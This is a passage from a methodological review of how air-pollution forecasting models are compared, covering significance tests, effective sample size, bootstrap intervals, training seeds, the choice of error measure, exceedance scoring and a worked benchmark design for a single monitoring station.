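Here $e_{A,t}$ and $e_{B,t}$ are the models' errors, and the loss $L$ is usually the absolute or squared error. If the forecasts are equally accurate, $d_t$ averages zero in the long run. For $T$ forecasts made $h$ steps ahead, the test statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega/\sqrt{T}}, \qquad \hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the statistic as essentially a robust t-statistic. The covariance terms make it robust, because they widen the margin of error when good and bad days come in runs.

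The sum stops at $h-1$ because the best possible forecasts have errors that are correlated over at most that many steps. Real forecasts may do worse. Suppose two models make one-day-ahead forecasts for 365 days. Model A's absolute error is 0.35 µg/m³ higher on average, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 3. With $h=1$ the formula includes no covariances and gives

$$DM = \frac{0.35}{3/\sqrt{365}} = 2.23$$

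which looks significant. But if the differences have a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, fading geometrically after that, the long-run variance is $9\times 1.5/0.5 = 27$ instead of 9, and the statistic falls to 1.29. The researcher should therefore check how far the correlation extends and include more terms if necessary.

The test rejects too often when $T$ is small. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, give the usual correction, which dates from 1997:

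$$DM^{*} = DM\,\sqrt{\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}}$$

The researcher then compares the result with a t-distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom. For seven-day-ahead forecasts, the correction shrinks the statistic by 22% with 30 forecasts but by 2% with 365.

The formula can fail in very short tests because the estimated variance $\hat\omega^2$ may be negative. In simulations of forecasts six steps ahead, Harvey and colleagues found that the estimate was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% with eight. They recommend a different variance estimate that is based on the slow fluctuations in the differences and cannot be negative.

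In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) himself warns against the common practice of using the test to compare models. He writes that it was meant for comparing forecasts, such as when we want to know whether one set of forecasts for 2024 was better than another. To find out which model describes the series better, he prefers simpler methods that use the full sample, because holding back part of the record wastes data that could help to decide between the models.

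Full-sample comparisons are difficult when the candidates include learned models. Akaike's information criterion, for example, rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that its values are not comparable between families of models, and that the number of parameters in a machine-learning model is a poor measure of its complexity. Held-out forecasts are therefore the main way to compare SARIMA with boosted trees.

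The test is also defensible for comparing forecasting methods, where a method includes how the researcher fits the model. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, cite a 2006 result by Giacomini and White that the test still applies when the uncertainty from fitting does not vanish, as with a sliding window of fixed length. A study that uses the test this way should word its conclusion as a claim about the forecasts, such as "SARIMA, refitted monthly on three years of data, had the lower error in 2024".

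### How much information a year of hourly errors contains

A year of hourly forecasts gives 8,760 error differences, which sounds like a large sample. But if model A misses a smog episode that model B predicts, A does worse for many hours in a row, and those hours amount to roughly one piece of evidence. When neighbouring differences have a correlation $r$ that fades geometrically, the number of independent differences that would carry the same information is about

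$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

With $n=8{,}760$ and $r=0.95$, the effective sample size is 8,760 × 0.05/1.95 = 225. The table also shows the smallest average difference that would be significant at the 5% level, assuming hourly differences have a standard deviation of 4 µg/m³.

| Correlation between neighbouring hours | Equivalent independent hours | Smallest significant difference (µg/m³) |
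|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,760 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2,920 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 973 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 225 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 44 | 1.18 |

A researcher who treats the hours as independent when the correlation is 0.95 will report a margin of error about six times too small.

The correlation in the formula is that of the error differences, not of the pollutant. It may be low for good one-hour forecasts, but it is likely to be high for 24-hour forecasts issued every hour, because the periods they cover overlap. The formula can also overstate the number of independent observations. If one model is better in winter and the other in summer, the differences stay correlated for months, and a year of data contains only one winter however often the monitor takes readings.

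When the correlation between steps is strong, the Diebold-Mariano test becomes unreliable. Coroneo and Iacone simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts, one of which ignored a slow-moving influence on the target. With 100 forecasts, a common version of the test should have found a false difference 5% of the time. It found one 26% of the time when the influence had a correlation of 0.9 between steps, and 45% when the correlation was 0.95.

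The test also missed real differences. It detected a difference of a given size 99.5% of the time when the ignored influence had no persistence, but only 34% of the time when the correlation was 0.75.

Coroneo and Iacone warn that naive benchmarks make this worse. A forecast fixed at the long-run mean, for example, is too low throughout a smoggy fortnight, so its errors come in long runs. This can make it harder to show that a good model beats a poor benchmark than that it beats a close rival. In their euro-area inflation example, the squared error one quarter ahead was 0.135 for an autoregressive forecast and 1.418 for a constant forecast of 2%. They report that the test failed to reject equal accuracy even though the benchmarks were clearly worse at short horizons. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that two forecasts are equally good.

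In simulations reported in Ashley (2003), *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, a 20% cut in mean squared error (about 11% in RMSE) typically needed more than 100 test observations to be significant at the 5% level. The next table gives some of Ashley's thresholds as reductions in RMSE, for two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, as they might if both models miss the same episodes.

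| Correlation of each model's errors from one step to the next | 20 forecasts | 40 forecasts | 80 forecasts | 160 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 11% | 8% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 26% | 20% | 16% |

Many of the gaps in published comparisons are far smaller than this. For example, the LSTM's 1.3% lead over linear regression in Dallas could be significant only if the two models made almost identical errors. That is possible when they have the same few inputs, but Masud and colleagues needed a significance test to support their conclusion.

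The same reasoning gives a rough number of test months for a study like the one in Elche. If the monthly difference in skill between two models has a standard deviation $s$ and a true average $\delta$, the number of independent months needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is about

$$n = 7.8\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting a true difference of 10 points takes about 18 months of test data, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 70 months. Few stations have records long enough to set aside nearly six years for testing, so a study of one station will often have to report that two close models are indistinguishable.

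### Moving-block bootstrap intervals

A confidence interval is more useful than a yes-or-no test because it shows how large the difference might be. The moving-block bootstrap produces one without a formula for the variance. For a year of daily differences between two models, it works as follows:

1. List every run of seven consecutive days, of which a year has 359.
2. Draw 52 of these blocks at random, allowing repeats, and join them into an artificial year.
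3. Average the differences in that year.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.6 µg/m³, the data favour one model but leave the size of its advantage uncertain. If it runs from −0.2 to 0.6, either model could be better. To get an interval for a skill score, the researcher recalculates the whole score for each artificial year, using the same days for the model and the reference forecast.

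Drawing whole blocks preserves the runs of good and bad days, and losing these runs makes the interval too narrow. If the hourly differences have a correlation of 0.95 from one hour to the next, the interval is about 84% too narrow when single hours are drawn, about 35% with one-day blocks and about 6% with one-week blocks.

Longer blocks are not always better, because a year contains only about twelve month-long blocks, and an interval based on so few is unreliable. Coroneo and Iacone cite simulations in which the bootstrap gave useful guidance only when the dependence was not too strong for the length of the sample. Resampling also cannot show how the models would do in conditions missing from the test period, such as a dust storm, because the artificial years contain only data from that period.

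### Repeated training seeds

A neural network's results also depend on chance. Training starts from random parameters and usually processes the data in random order, so two runs with different seeds (the numbers that set this randomness) give different forecasts. In the 23-week Beijing test, changing only the seed moved NeuralProphet from behind Prophet to ahead of it.

Researchers can average the scores of several runs, but this removes only one of the two kinds of luck. If the test period contributes a variance $\sigma_{\text{test}}^2$ to the measured gap and each seed adds $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2$, the variance after $k$ runs is

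$$\sigma_{\text{test}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{k}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 2% between test periods and 1% between seeds. The uncertainty is then 2.24% with one run and 2.05% with five, and no number of runs can reduce it below 2%. A tiny spread over ten seeds therefore shows that training is stable, but not that the network would be more accurate than the other models next year.

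The reported score should reflect how the agency would produce its forecasts. If it would run a single trained network, the average score over the seeds is a fair estimate, and the worst run is also useful to know. If it would average the forecasts of five networks, the researcher should score that average forecast, which is often more accurate than the typical run. Reporting the best seed gives a network an unfair advantage over models such as SARIMA that have only one result, unless the researcher chose that seed on validation data.

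### The best of 44 algorithms

The best of 44 models, like the best of 20 versions of one network, looks better on the test period than it is. The effect is smaller when the test days help or hurt all the models alike. The 44 models also form 946 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would give about 47 significant differences.

In *PM2.5/PM10 Forecasting System with Benchmarking of 44 Machine Learning Algorithms*, Mamani-Suclla, Villavicencio-Siu and Arroyo-Paz (2026) compared 44 models on data from Arequipa, Peru. Four low-cost sensors took readings every ten minutes for about 180 days, and the models forecast the next reading. The researchers trained on the first 70% of 25,920 records, validated on the next 15% and tested on the last 15%. A 15% test set would cover 27 days, but they also give its size as 5,192 records, or about 36 days,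 which is 20% of the data. Either way, they ranked all 44 models on roughly one month from one season.

The table shows some of the PM2.5 results. The stacked ensemble uses a linear regression to combine the forecasts of several other models. Mamani-Suclla and colleagues added it after comparing the individual algorithms.

| Model | RMSE (µg/m³) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked ensemble | 1.98 | 0.90 |
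| Gradient boosting, CatBoost, LightGBM | 1.99 | 0.90 |
| XGBoost | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| LSTM | 2.31 | 0.87 |
| Linear regression | 3.52 | 0.69 |
| Autoregression | 6.28 | 0.01 |
| Last value | 8.21 | −0.68 |
| SARIMA | 10.68 | −1.85 |

Mamani-Suclla and colleagues recommend the stacked ensemble. Its lead over the next models on PM2.5 was 0.01 µg/m³, or 0.5%, while the sensors are accurate only to about 10%. On PM10 it tied with gradient boosting and CatBoost at 3.01. They tested the PM2.5 lead over gradient boosting with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one model's errors tend to be smaller, and got a p-value of about 0.08. The test assumes that the differences between the two models' errors are independent, but neighbouring ten-minute differences are probably positively correlated, which would make the evidence even weaker.

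They also seem to have chosen the ensemble's members by their errors on the test period, which would make the ensemble look more accurate than it is when scored on the same days. The best evidence for it comes from a second dataset, from Mexico City, where the stacked ensemble had an R² of 0.55, against 0.46 for a weighted average of models.

Mamani-Suclla and colleagues' second conclusion is that classical statistical models perform poorly, but they almost certainly ran those baselines badly. Repeating the last reading scored −0.68 on a ten-minute forecast, even though the boosted trees use that reading as an input. Autoregression scored almost exactly zero, which suggests that the classical models forecast the whole test from a single origin, while the learned models received a new reading every ten minutes. The seasonal models were also handicapped by a cycle of 24 steps, which is a day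 in hourly data but only four hours in these ten-minute readings. A daily cycle would have needed 144 steps.

The seasonal naive forecast might have done much better with the correct cycle length. CatBoost's R² was 0.90 both at ten minutes and at an hour ahead, so its accuracy hardly depended on a very recent reading. Mamani-Suclla and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models learned lasting relations with weather and time of day. A strong daily cycle would also explain it, and a seasonal naive forecast with the right cycle length would show how much of the accuracy requires a learned model.

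The usual protection is to choose the winner on the validation period, then test only that model against a few baselines named in advance. If the winner is instead compared with all 43 others on the test data, a simple safeguard is to divide the 5% threshold by 43, so that a difference counts only if its p-value is below about 0.0012. In Arequipa, the p-value for the ensemble's lead over gradient boosting would be far above that, and the leading models would have to share first place. An agency could then choose between them by training time. LightGBM trained in half a second, whereas the stacked ensemble took nearly eight minutes in the hour-ahead test.

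## How the error measure changes the ranking

Changing the error measure can reverse the ranking of two models on the same test hours. In Du and colleagues' second Beijing test, an LSTM had a lower RMSE than ARIMA but a higher MAE, probably because of a fault in one of the models. The ranking can also reverse when neither model is faulty, because the forecast with the lowest expected RMSE is generally not the one with the lowest expected MAE.

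### The best forecast under each measure

The daily PM10 record from Elche that García Crespi and colleagues used has a mean of 20.1 µg/m³ and, according to *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), a median of 18.0. A few very dusty days pull the mean above the median. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the concentration follows a normal curve, can reproduce both numbers. Its median is $e^{\mu}$ and its mean is $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$, so

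$$\sigma^2 = 2\ln\frac{20.1}{18} = 0.221$$

Suppose a forecaster knows this distribution and nothing else about tomorrow's concentration $Y$, and has to issue a single number $x$. The expected squared error is

$$E(Y-x)^2 = \text{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-x)^2$$

which is smallest when $x$ is the mean, 20.1.

Raising the forecast $x$ slightly increases the absolute error on every day that turns out below $x$ and reduces it by the same amount on every day above $x$. These changes cancel when half the days lie on each side, so the best forecast is the median, 18.

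The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each absolute error by the observed value, so an error of a given size counts three times as much when the outcome is 10 µg/m³ as when it is 30. By the same balancing argument, the best forecast is the median of a reweighted distribution with density proportional to $f(y)/y$, where $f$ is the original density. For a lognormal, this reweighting lowers $\mu$ to $\mu-\sigma^2$ and leaves $\sigma$ unchanged, so the best forecast is $18\,e^{-0.221} = 14.4$ µg/m³.

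The table shows the expected errors of the three forecasts.

| Forecast every day | RMSE (µg/m³) | MAE (µg/m³) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.1 (mean) | 9.99 | 7.47 | 46% |
| 18.0 (median) | 10.21 | 7.27 | 40% |
| 14.4 | 11.48 | 7.90 | 36% |

The three forecasts are based on the same knowledge, but each is best by a different measure. *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (Kolassa, 2020) makes the general point that the best one-number summary of a predicted distribution depends on the measure used.

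The mean and median forecasts differ by 2 to 3% in RMSE or MAE, about as much as many published models differ from each other. The gap would usually be smaller for a good model, whose predicted distribution for tomorrow is narrower than the distribution over all days. With half the $\sigma$, it falls below 1%. However, Elche's real record has a heavier tail than the lognormal, which would almost never produce the observed maximum of 218.3 µg/m³.

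*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives a more extreme case, in which three simulated forecasters predicted a volatile asset price on 100,000 days. The first knew how the price was generated and forecast its true mean, the second always forecast 5, and the third always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest squared error, but the constant 0.05 had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). When an informed forecaster issued the median instead, the absolute error fell to 0.86. The simulated price was far more skewed than daily PM10, so ranking reversals in pollution forecasts should be milder.

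### Training on one measure and testing on another

A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the mean, and one trained to minimise absolute error learns to forecast the median, so each is at a disadvantage when judged by the other measure. Hewamalage and colleagues report seeing papers that rank models by MAE but train their own model on absolute error and its competitors on squared error. In the Elche example, that difference in training alone would lower the favoured model's MAE by 2.7%.

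The same handicap can arise by accident. Researchers often train on the logarithm of the concentration, because the logged values have fewer extremes, and then convert the forecasts back. If the errors are symmetrical on the log scale, the converted forecast is a median. Researchers should convert it to the mean before calculating RMSE, which in this example means multiplying by 20.1/18 = 1.12. Models that output quantiles, such as Chronos-2, supply a median directly. The main score in Air Quality Arena is a scaled MAE, so any baseline trained on squared error would have been at a slight disadvantage.

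The choice also matters when an agency averages hourly forecasts to get a daily one. Unlike means, the medians of skewed quantities generally do not add up to the median of the total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example with two independent series, each with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The medians add up to 3.356, but the median of the total is 3.672. When the series had a correlation of 0.78, the median of the total was only 3.420, so the shortfall should be small for neighbouring hours, which closely resemble each other. Still, an agency that averages 24 hourly medians will tend to forecast too low a daily value, which is a worse error for a warning service than forecasting too high.

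### Percentage errors and averages of ratios

MAPE is popular because it has no units, but it is unreliable when concentrations are low. If a monitor reads 2 µg/m³ and the forecast was 6, the error is 200%, though a difference of 4 µg/m³ has no practical importance. A forecast of 70 µg/m³ on a day that reaches 100 has an error of only 30%. At a reading of zero, the percentage error is undefined or infinite, and *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* notes many infinite values in its own tables.

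Percentage errors are also lopsided, because a positive forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. In Gneiting's simulation, where the price often came close to zero, the best strategy by MAPE was to forecast almost zero every day, which gave an average error of 100%.

The next table compares two invented models over three hours, with concentrations in µg/m³.

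| Observed | Model A | Error | Model B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 200% | 2 | 0% |
| 40 | 42 | 5% | 28 | 30% |
| 120 | 110 | 8% | 84 | 30% |
| Average of the percentages | | 71% | | 20% |
| Total error / total observed | | 10% | | 30% |

Model B has a much lower MAPE than model A, although it badly underestimates both of the hours that matter. MAPE averages the ratio of the absolute error to the observed concentration in each hour. The measure in the last row, sometimes called the weighted MAPE, is the MAE divided by the mean observed concentration, and it favours model A. On a given set of test hours, it always ranks models in the same order as the MAE.

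Xu and colleagues found a similar reversal in AirQualityBench. For forecasts 12 hours ahead, the transformer STTN ranked first of twelve networks by both MAE and RMSE but seventh by MAPE. Another transformer, PDFormer, ranked first by MAPE. Low readings may not fully explain this, because the overall scores combine six pollutants and carbon monoxide has by far the largest errors in its own units. Xu and colleagues dropped observed values below 0.1 before computing MAPE, which prevents division by zero, but an error of 2 on a reading of 0.2 still counts as 1,000%. The published MAPE for one network, ASTGCN, rises from 1.40 at 6 hours to 13.43 at 12 and falls to 1.66 at 18, while its MAE hardly changes. A few tiny readings or a typing error could cause such a jump.

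Researchers face the same choice when they combine results from several stations or months, as with the monthly skill scores in Elche. Suppose model A's MAE is half of model B's at one station and twice model B's at another. The average ratio of A's error to B's is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, so A looks 25% worse. The average ratio of B's error to A's is also 1.25, so whichever model is used as the reference looks better. The geometric mean, √(0.5 × 2) = 1, gives a tie in both directions. Adding up each model's errors before dividing is also consistent, but it gives polluted stations more weight because their errors are larger.

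### R² and averaged stations

R² divides the squared error by the variance of the test values, so it changes with the test period even when the forecasts are equally accurate. A model with an RMSE of 10 µg/m³ has an R² of 0.94 in a winter when the standard deviation of concentrations is 40 µg/m³, and 0.31 in a summer when it is 12 µg/m³. A higher R² in one paper than in another is therefore not evidence of a better model.

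Pooling stations can produce a high R² without any forecasting skill. If two stations have average concentrations of 20 and 80 µg/m³ and a standard deviation of 10 at each, a forecast that always repeats each station's own average has an R² of zero at both. Pooling the two records raises the variance from 100 to 1,000 because the stations' averages differ, and the same forecasts then have an R² of 0.90.

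Averaging stations into one city-wide series also raises R², because it smooths out local fluctuations that are hard to predict. *Benchmarking Deep Learning for PM2.5 Forecasting in IoT-Based Smart Cities* (Badouch and Belhoucine, 2026) uses the Beijing multi-site data to forecast the next hour's PM2.5, both for the average of the 12 stations and for one station, Dongsi. The table gives some of the results. Its last column is the standard deviation of the values used to test each model, calculated from the other two columns as RMSE/√(1 − R²).

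| Series | Model | RMSE (µg/m³) | R² | Standard deviation of test values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City average | ARIMA | 6.51 | 0.973 | 39 |
| City average | XGBoost | 11.67 | 0.963 | 61 |
| City average | Transformer | 15.07 | 0.939 | 61 |
| City average | LSTM | 23.81 | 0.847 | 61 |
| Dongsi | ARIMA | 15.70 | 0.899 | 49 |
| Dongsi | Transformer | 20.31 | 0.902 | 65 |
| Dongsi | LSTM | 25.08 | 0.855 | 66 |

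Badouch and Belhoucine attribute ARIMA's R² of 0.973 to the averaging, which removes short local events and leaves a smooth series that suits ARIMA. A rough calculation supports their point about averaging. The stations had an average correlation of 0.88, so about 88% of a station's variance is shared by all the stations and 12% is local. Averaging 12 stations cuts the local part to about 1%. If the shared part were perfectly predictable and the local part unpredictable, R² could reach 0.88 at one station and 0.99 for the average. ARIMA and the transformer scored slightly above 0.88 at Dongsi, which suggests that some of the local variation is also predictable.

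Badouch and Belhoucine's comparison between models is less reliable, because the last column should be the same for every model tested on the same series, and it is not. ARIMA was refitted every hour and tested on only 500 hours, about three weeks, whereas the 15% of the record set aside for testing is more than 5,000 hours. Pollution evidently varied less during ARIMA's test hours. At Dongsi, ARIMA's RMSE was 23% lower than the transformer's, yet the transformer's R² was 0.003 higher. They conclude from the R² values that the transformer is better at single stations. Neither measure can support a ranking when the test hours differ, and a fair test would score every model on the same 500 hours.

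### Errors on scaled data

Some papers report errors on the scaled values used to train the networks. An MAE of 0.02 means 10 µg/m³ if the scaling maps concentrations from 0 to 500 µg/m³ onto the range 0 to 1, but 2 µg/m³ if it maps concentrations from 0 to 100 µg/m³. Readers can't compare a scaled error with one in µg/m³ unless the paper states the original range. For standardised data, the conversion factor is the standard deviation, or its square for squared errors. Errors calculated on log concentrations have no fixed conversion factor.

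Scaling a single series linearly does not change the ranking by RMSE or MAE. Scaling several stations separately can change it, because an error of 5 µg/m³ then counts for more at a clean station than at a polluted one. Xu and colleagues require converting every model's forecasts back to the original units before scoring.

### Days above the limit

Directive 2024/2881 (European Union, 2024) keeps the current daily limit for PM10 at 50 µg/m³, which a station may exceed on up to 35 days a year. By 1 January 2030, countries must meet a limit of 45 µg/m³ with at most 18 exceedances. The thresholds for informing and alerting the public are both a daily average of 90 µg/m³. The European Environment Agency's *Particulate matter PM10* reports that 12.5% of stations were above the current daily limit in 2024.

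In the lognormal example, about 1.5% of days exceed 50 µg/m³ and about 2.5% exceed 45. A model that never warns of an exceedance of the 2030 limit is therefore right on 97.5% of days. Useful measures leave out the many clean days that nobody expected to be polluted:

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}},\qquad \text{Recall}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

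$$\text{Critical success index}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}$$

Precision is the share of warnings that were right, and recall is the share of exceedances that the service warned of. The table applies them to 1,000 invented days, 25 of which exceed the limit. The last two columns could come from the same model if the service issued warnings for forecasts above 38 µg/m³ in one case and above 45 µg/m³ in the other.

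| | Never warn | Warn above 38 | Warn above 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misses | 25 | 10 | 17 |
| False alarms | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Correct days without a warning | 975 | 955 | 973 |
| Share of days correct | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| Precision | undefined | 43% | 80% |
| Recall | 0% | 60% | 32% |
| Critical success index | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Warning above 38 µg/m³ catches most of the exceedances but is right on fewer days than never warning. Compared with the higher threshold, it gives seven fewer misses and 18 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss does more than 18/7, or about 2.6, times as much harm as a false alarm. Since the threshold can change the scores this much, a fair comparison has to choose it in the same way for every model, using the validation period.

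These scores are also uncertain. A recall of 60% measured on 25 exceedances has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, even if the exceedances are independent. A station like the one in the example would have only about nine exceedances in a test year, and several could belong to the same dust episode.

A model can have the lowest RMSE or MAE and still be poor at warnings. Suppose tomorrow's concentration has a lognormal distribution with a median of 36 µg/m³ and the same $\sigma$ as before. The mean is then 40, so a perfect forecast of either the mean or the median stays below 45, even though the chance of exceeding 45 is 32%. If a miss is $C$ times as harmful as a false alarm, the service should warn whenever the probability is above $1/(1+C)$. With $C=4$, that threshold is 20%, so the service should issue a warning for tomorrow. It needs a probability to apply this rule, and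 a forecast of a single concentration does not provide one.

Testing peak forecasts by computing the RMSE only on days that turned out to be polluted favours models that always forecast high values, because their false alarms fall on days outside the test. Giving polluted days more weight has a similar effect. Gneiting shows that weighting changes which forecast is best. In the Elche example, weighting squared errors by the observed concentration raises the best forecast from 20.1 to 25.1 µg/m³.

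### Scoring intervals and probabilities

The usual score for a probability $p$ of exceeding a limit is the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the exceedance happened and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, but the raw score can mislead when exceedances are rare. If they happen on 2.5% of days, forecasting 2.5% every day scores 0.0244, which looks excellent, but forecasting 0% every day scores 0.0250. The score is therefore more informative as a skill score, which measures the improvement over always forecasting the long-run frequency.

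For a quantile forecast, the level that the concentration should stay below with probability $\alpha$, the usual score is the pinball loss:

$$L_\alpha(q,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\alpha)(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

If the forecast 90% quantile is 33 µg/m³, the loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18 for an observation of 53 and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for an observation of 23. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error, so the median is again the best forecast.

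A 90% interval should contain the observation 90% of the time, but coverage alone is a poor test because an interval from 0 to 1,000 µg/m³ nearly always contains it. The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty when the observation falls outside. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the observation to the nearest end of the interval. An interval from 8 to 39 µg/m³ scores 31 when it contains the observation and 31 + 20 × 6 = 151 when the observation is 45 µg/m³.

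The continuous ranked probability score, the second measure in Air Quality Arena, equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. For a single-number forecast it reduces to the absolute error. In that benchmark, PatchTST ranked much higher by this score than by scaled absolute error. Like MAE, the score mostly reflects ordinary days, so a warning service should also check the Brier score for forecasts of exceeding its warning limit.

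### One agreed measure or several

Researchers who compute six error measures can emphasise the one that favours their model. Gneiting argues for either announcing the measure in advance or asking forecasters for a specific quantity, such as the mean or a quantile. Otherwise, forecasters do not know what to aim for. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, recommends starting from the decision the forecast will inform, then choosing the quantity to forecast, and only then choosing the error measure and the training loss.

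An agency often uses a forecast for more than one decision, such as publishing a concentration for the public every day and issuing warnings on a few days a year. No single error measure covers both. Using several measures also helps to expose faults. For the LSTMs tested in Beijing, the RMSE was almost equal to the MAE, which suggested a constant offset in the forecasts.

The choice of error measure may matter less than this dispute suggests, at least when ranks are averaged over many series. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical study, found that the average ranks of forecasting methods differed only slightly between measures. Reversals on individual series can cancel out in such averages. A comparison at one station doesn't average over series, so models with similar accuracy can easily swap ranks when the measure changes.

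The two positions are compatible if the researcher names one primary measure for each decision before the test and reports the others as secondary. The researcher should then let each model issue the forecast that suits each measure, such as a mean for RMSE, a median for MAE and a probability for warnings. Under that rule, the informed forecaster in Gneiting's simulation would also have had the lowest absolute error, 0.86 against 0.96.

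## A worked benchmark design for one monitoring station

The following protocol is an illustration, using hourly PM2.5 from an invented city station for 2021 to 2025. The numbers, such as 20 tuning trials per model, are reasonable choices that another team could change before it sees any test results. Supporters of learned models should be able to accept the design because it gives those models weather forecasts, long histories and a search for good settings. Defenders of simple models get strong baselines that receive new readings before every forecast. The conclusion names the station and the year, as sceptics of single-dataset rankings will want.

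### The data audit

The team sets the audit rules using the data for 2021 to 2024 and applies them unchanged to 2025.

| Item | What to check | Rule in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who published the file, and the download date | Use the monitoring network's own archive and keep the untouched download |
| Measured or estimated | Whether an instrument recorded each value | Only measured values count as targets |
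| Units | Concentration or index; annual mean against the official one | µg/m³; investigate any gap above 10% |
| Time zone | Summer clock changes; whether a stamp marks the start or end of an hour | Local standard time all year, stamped at the end of the hour |
| Gaps | Number, length and season | Leave target gaps empty; require 75% valid hours in each quarter of 2025 |
| Impossible values | Error codes such as −999; long flat stretches | Treat codes and values below −5 as missing; keep peaks unless the operator has marked them invalid |
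| Instrument changes | Dates of replacements, software updates and moves | Use one consistent version of the readings |

Comparing a file's annual mean with the official figure takes a minute and would have exposed the Beijing file whose average was more than six times the official level. Misreading the time stamps can leak future data into a forecast. If they mark the start of each hour, the row labelled 00:00 covers the hour after midnight, so a forecast made at midnight that uses this row as an input already contains the first value it is meant to predict.

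The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to correct years of readings from one type of monitor, the Teledyne T640. Published studies cited in EPA's supplementary notes (2024) found that its PM2.5 readings were generally too high compared with the reference method. According to an EPA overview (2024), all the primary T640 monitors in the United States received a software correction between June and December 2023, and in May 2024 the agency announced a correction of the older data. EPA's *Quick Reference Guide to T640/T640X Data* (2024) lists the archive's method codes as 236 for raw T640 readings, 736 for corrected ones and 636 for readings from updated monitors.

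At such a station, the benchmark record should join codes 736 and 636. Including the raw readings, code 236, could give two values for the same hour. Using them instead of the corrected readings, code 736, would make most of the training period read higher than the test year. If the raw readings were 20% too high throughout training, an average of past years would forecast 2025 about 20% too high. Persistence would be unaffected because it uses only recent readings, so it would gain an unfair advantage. The correction came out in 2024, so a forecaster working in January 2025 could have used it.

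An LSTM needs a number for every input hour, even when the monitor failed. The design fills each missing hour with the value from a week earlier, or with the most recent earlier reading if that is missing too, as Gondal and colleagues did. An extra input marks each filled hour. *Same-Hour Estimation and Multi-Horizon Forecasting of PM2.5 in Beijing* (2026) describes another safe method, which fills missing inputs with the median of the training data and also marks them. When Xu and colleagues removed such markers from the network D2STGNN in AirQualityBench, its overall 12-hour error rose from 6.62 to 7.45, or about 13%.

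Before the test, the team overwrites every reading after a forecast origin with 9,999 and runs the forecast again. If the forecast changes, the code is using future data. Gondal and colleagues ran a similar check on the placeholders for missing future inputs, and no scored forecast changed.

### Dates, origins and refitting

| Period | Days | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | 1,095 | Train the models while searching for settings |
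| 2024 | 366 | Choose the settings and the finalists |
| 2025 | 365 | Test once |

Every forecast starts at midnight and covers the next 24 hours, which gives 365 test forecasts and at most 8,760 scored hours. The models may use any reading that the network had published by midnight. If readings appear an hour late, no model can use the reading for the last hour before midnight, and the persistence forecast repeats the reading before it.

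During the search, each candidate trains once on 2021 to 2023 and forecasts from every midnight in 2024. The team then fixes the settings. On the first day of each month in 2025, it refits every locally trained model and the input scaling on all the data from 2021 to the end of the previous month. The networks train for the number of passes that worked best in 2024, because no separate year remains for deciding when to stop. Between refits, SARIMA keeps the same coefficients but receives the new readings before every forecast. The team uses the pretrained model as its developer released it.

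Using a whole year for validation leaves less data for the search, but a short one can give misleading results. Gondal and colleagues chose their settings on four weeks in December and January, when NeuralProphet's error was slightly lower than Prophet's (27.59 against 28.52 µg/m³). Over the 23 test weeks, with both models frozen and the same training seed, NeuralProphet's error was 22% higher than Prophet's.

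Since 2025 is already over, the team should publish a dated protocol before it opens the 2025 file. Gondal and colleagues describe their evaluation as retrospective because they had examined the test period while developing their models. A team that has already examined its 2025 data could move the test to 2026.

### Entrants and the two tracks

| Entrant | Forecast | Settings to search |
|---|---|---|
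| Persistence | Latest published reading, repeated for 24 hours | None |
| Seasonal naive | Reading at the same hour yesterday | None |
| Hour-and-month average | Average training value for that hour of the day and calendar month | None |
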